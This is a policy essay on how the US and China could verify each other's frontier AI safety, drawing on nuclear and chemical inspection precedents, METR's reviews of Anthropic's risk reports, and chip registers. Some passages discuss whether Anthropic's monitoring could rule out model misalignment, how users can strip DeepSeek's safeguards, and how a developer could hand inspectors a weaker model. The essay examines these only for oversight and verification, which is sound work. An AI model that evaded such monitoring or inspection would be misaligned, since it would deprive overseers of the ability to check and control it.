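If a model leaves no trace outside the laboratory, foreign inspectors will have to enter it. China has accepted something like this in its civil nuclear industry. Under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, that took effect in 1989, China lists civil plants that the agency may inspect, and the agency chooses from the list. Inspectors have visited sites including the Qinshan power station and a uranium enrichment plant in Shaanxi.

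China did not have to agree to inspections, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them only in countries without nuclear weapons, and China is one of the five that the treaty allows to have them. China's agreement is therefore good evidence that an authoritarian government will sometimes let foreigners examine sensitive technology it could have kept closed.

But the inspections restrict very little. They exclude military sites, China can remove plants from its list, and the agency routinely inspects only a few of the many eligible plants. China has also stopped publishing the size of its civil plutonium stock, which it last reported for the end of 2016. Reporting was voluntary, so the government could stop without breaking a treaty.

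China may have found it easier to accept inspection of the Shaanxi plant because Russia provided the technology, and countries that sell nuclear equipment often want proof that the buyer is using it peacefully. The United States could similarly ask for inspections in return for advanced chips, as it did with G42. But China is trying to end its dependence on American chips, so this bargaining power may not last.

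Chemical inspections are a closer parallel to AI because they cover private companies and are compulsory under the Chemical Weapons Convention. International inspectors have visited Chinese chemical plants hundreds of times under the treaty. But a chemical company can usually keep its most valuable secrets while proving that it is not making nerve gas, whereas an AI laboratory's most valuable secrets are often in the model and training methods that inspectors would want to see.

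### What Chinese developers publish

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments modelled on those that AI companies from several countries had made in Seoul that year. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek was missing from a second round in 2025. It also reports that companies worldwide had complied unevenly with the Seoul commitments, and that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

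That verdict is more than a year old, and at least one leading Chinese developer has published safety results. In September 2025 DeepSeek included safety tests in a *Nature* paper on its R1 model. The company rated the model's safety as moderate, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that users could bypass its protections or weaken them by retraining it. The tests mostly concerned harmful answers and, unlike a frontier safety policy, do not commit DeepSeek to any precautions.

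More detailed evidence comes from Chinese institutes. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published results for Chinese and foreign models alongside their 2025 risk framework. They used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute, which makes it easier for others to repeat the work. Concordia AI also runs a public monitoring platform that compares leading developers' models on risks such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. Its first report covered 50 models from 15 developers. The platform tests available models, so Concordia does not need companies to volunteer, but it cannot report on models that companies keep for themselves.

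The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, works more closely with companies. In July 2025 it released an assessment of 15 coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It classed two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", its safest category. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* praises the tests but notes that most of the results in CAICT's later research report are anonymous. One unnamed Chinese model, for example, produced harmful content far more often when testers tried to provoke it.

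CAICT invited companies to register models for assessments in June and July 2026, and planned to issue certificates and publicise the results afterwards. A company that expects to do badly can choose not to register. CAICT is also an institute of the industry ministry, which promotes the companies CAICT tests, so a foreign government could not treat a CAICT certificate as independent proof.

China's rules do not require the regular adversarial testing that would fill these gaps, according to the law professor Zhang Linghan in an interview that ChinAI quotes. They depend mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Such reporting may keep Beijing informed, but it doesn't help outsiders.

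### What American developers let outsiders see

American developers also decide most of what outsiders learn, but some have given independent evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a trial assessment of the agents they used internally.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

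The reviewers read Anthropic's internal report, including examples that the company had removed from the public version. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from that internal report. Anthropic had the right to block or redact their review but did neither. In mid-October the company gave six METR staff nearly the same internal access as its own risk team and kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis, as 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

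The next assessment, in November, shows how much a company can still withhold. METR was examining how far AI had sped up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". In its private report, it gave a central estimate just under two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was accurate, but readers could easily have imagined a much smaller number.

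METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help competitors move faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted the redactions made the work harder to check. METR's staff saw training records and interviewed researchers but did not ask to try the unreleased models.

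In its companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Readers still have to trust METR, but they know which company it examined, where it disagreed with that company and roughly what the company removed. Chinese institutes have published nothing comparable about an unreleased model. However, Anthropic volunteered for this scrutiny, and its openness does not help a Chinese official find out what other American laboratories are doing. That official also may not trust an American non-profit to report a breach that would embarrass the United States.

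### What Amodei and Beijing want

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a three-step plan to slow AI down. First, companies would give outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, much as some bank regulators keep supervisors inside banks. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

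Only the third step depends on China. Anthropic has begun the first step on its own, and Amodei wants governments to make other frontier companies follow. But he thinks a worldwide slowdown requires China's cooperation, and he wants the United States to keep its restrictions on chip exports in the meantime. In November, he repeated both points in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) and rejected a complete pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

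China's foreign ministry answered the first essay by calling for cooperation on AI and condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". It did not say whether China would admit inspectors. The state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook for containing China. But ABC News notes that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for a faster start on a system to manage AI risks, so Beijing is not dismissing the dangers of AI.

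Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that Beijing would wonder what cooperation on safety could look like while Washington was restricting China's access to computing power. The restrictions give Washington something to bargain with, but they also give Chinese officials a reason to suspect that foreign inspectors are there to find out how far behind China's laboratories are.

During Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI, with the next round due in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which include plans to exchange views on risks and benefits but do not mention inspection. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding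 after an accident, but each government would still decide what to report.

### Chips, sites and models

Inspectors could rely less on each government's word if they had a register of all advanced AI chips. Chip makers would report what they sold, and owners would report where each chip was. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how such chips had been used. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training, and the developer would keep records of the training run. Inspectors would pick some chips and repeat small parts of the run to see whether the records matched the fingerprints.

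Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a register listed a million chips, and 32,000 of them had taken part in a forbidden training run. If inspectors examined 100 at random and could recognise any that had taken part, they would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.968¹⁰⁰).

The calculation works only for chips on the register. A Chinese laboratory would have to admit buying smuggled Nvidia chips to register them, so it would probably keep them off the list. Washington might have to promise not to punish past smuggling, which would be hard to defend in Congress. Outsiders would also need production records from Chinese factories to know how many Chinese-made chips there were.

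Site visits could help to find unregistered chips. Inspectors would need permission to enter data centres at short notice, including those the government had not declared, and to look inside the servers and see electricity records. Satellite images could help them decide where to go. China's bitcoin mines show how much computing can continue under a national ban, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why counting servers would not be enough.

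Governments may also be reluctant to use the access they have. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another member country. The convention took effect in 1997, and by 2025 no country had demanded one.

Model testing requires the most sensitive access. To assess an unreleased model, outsiders would need time with it, permission to remove its safeguards, and records of its training. They could work on the developer's own computers, with no outside connection, to reduce the risk of someone stealing the weights. The developer might still hand over a model weaker than its best. Inspectors could guard against that by comparing the model's fingerprint with those saved on the registered chips, but this check depends on the register being complete.
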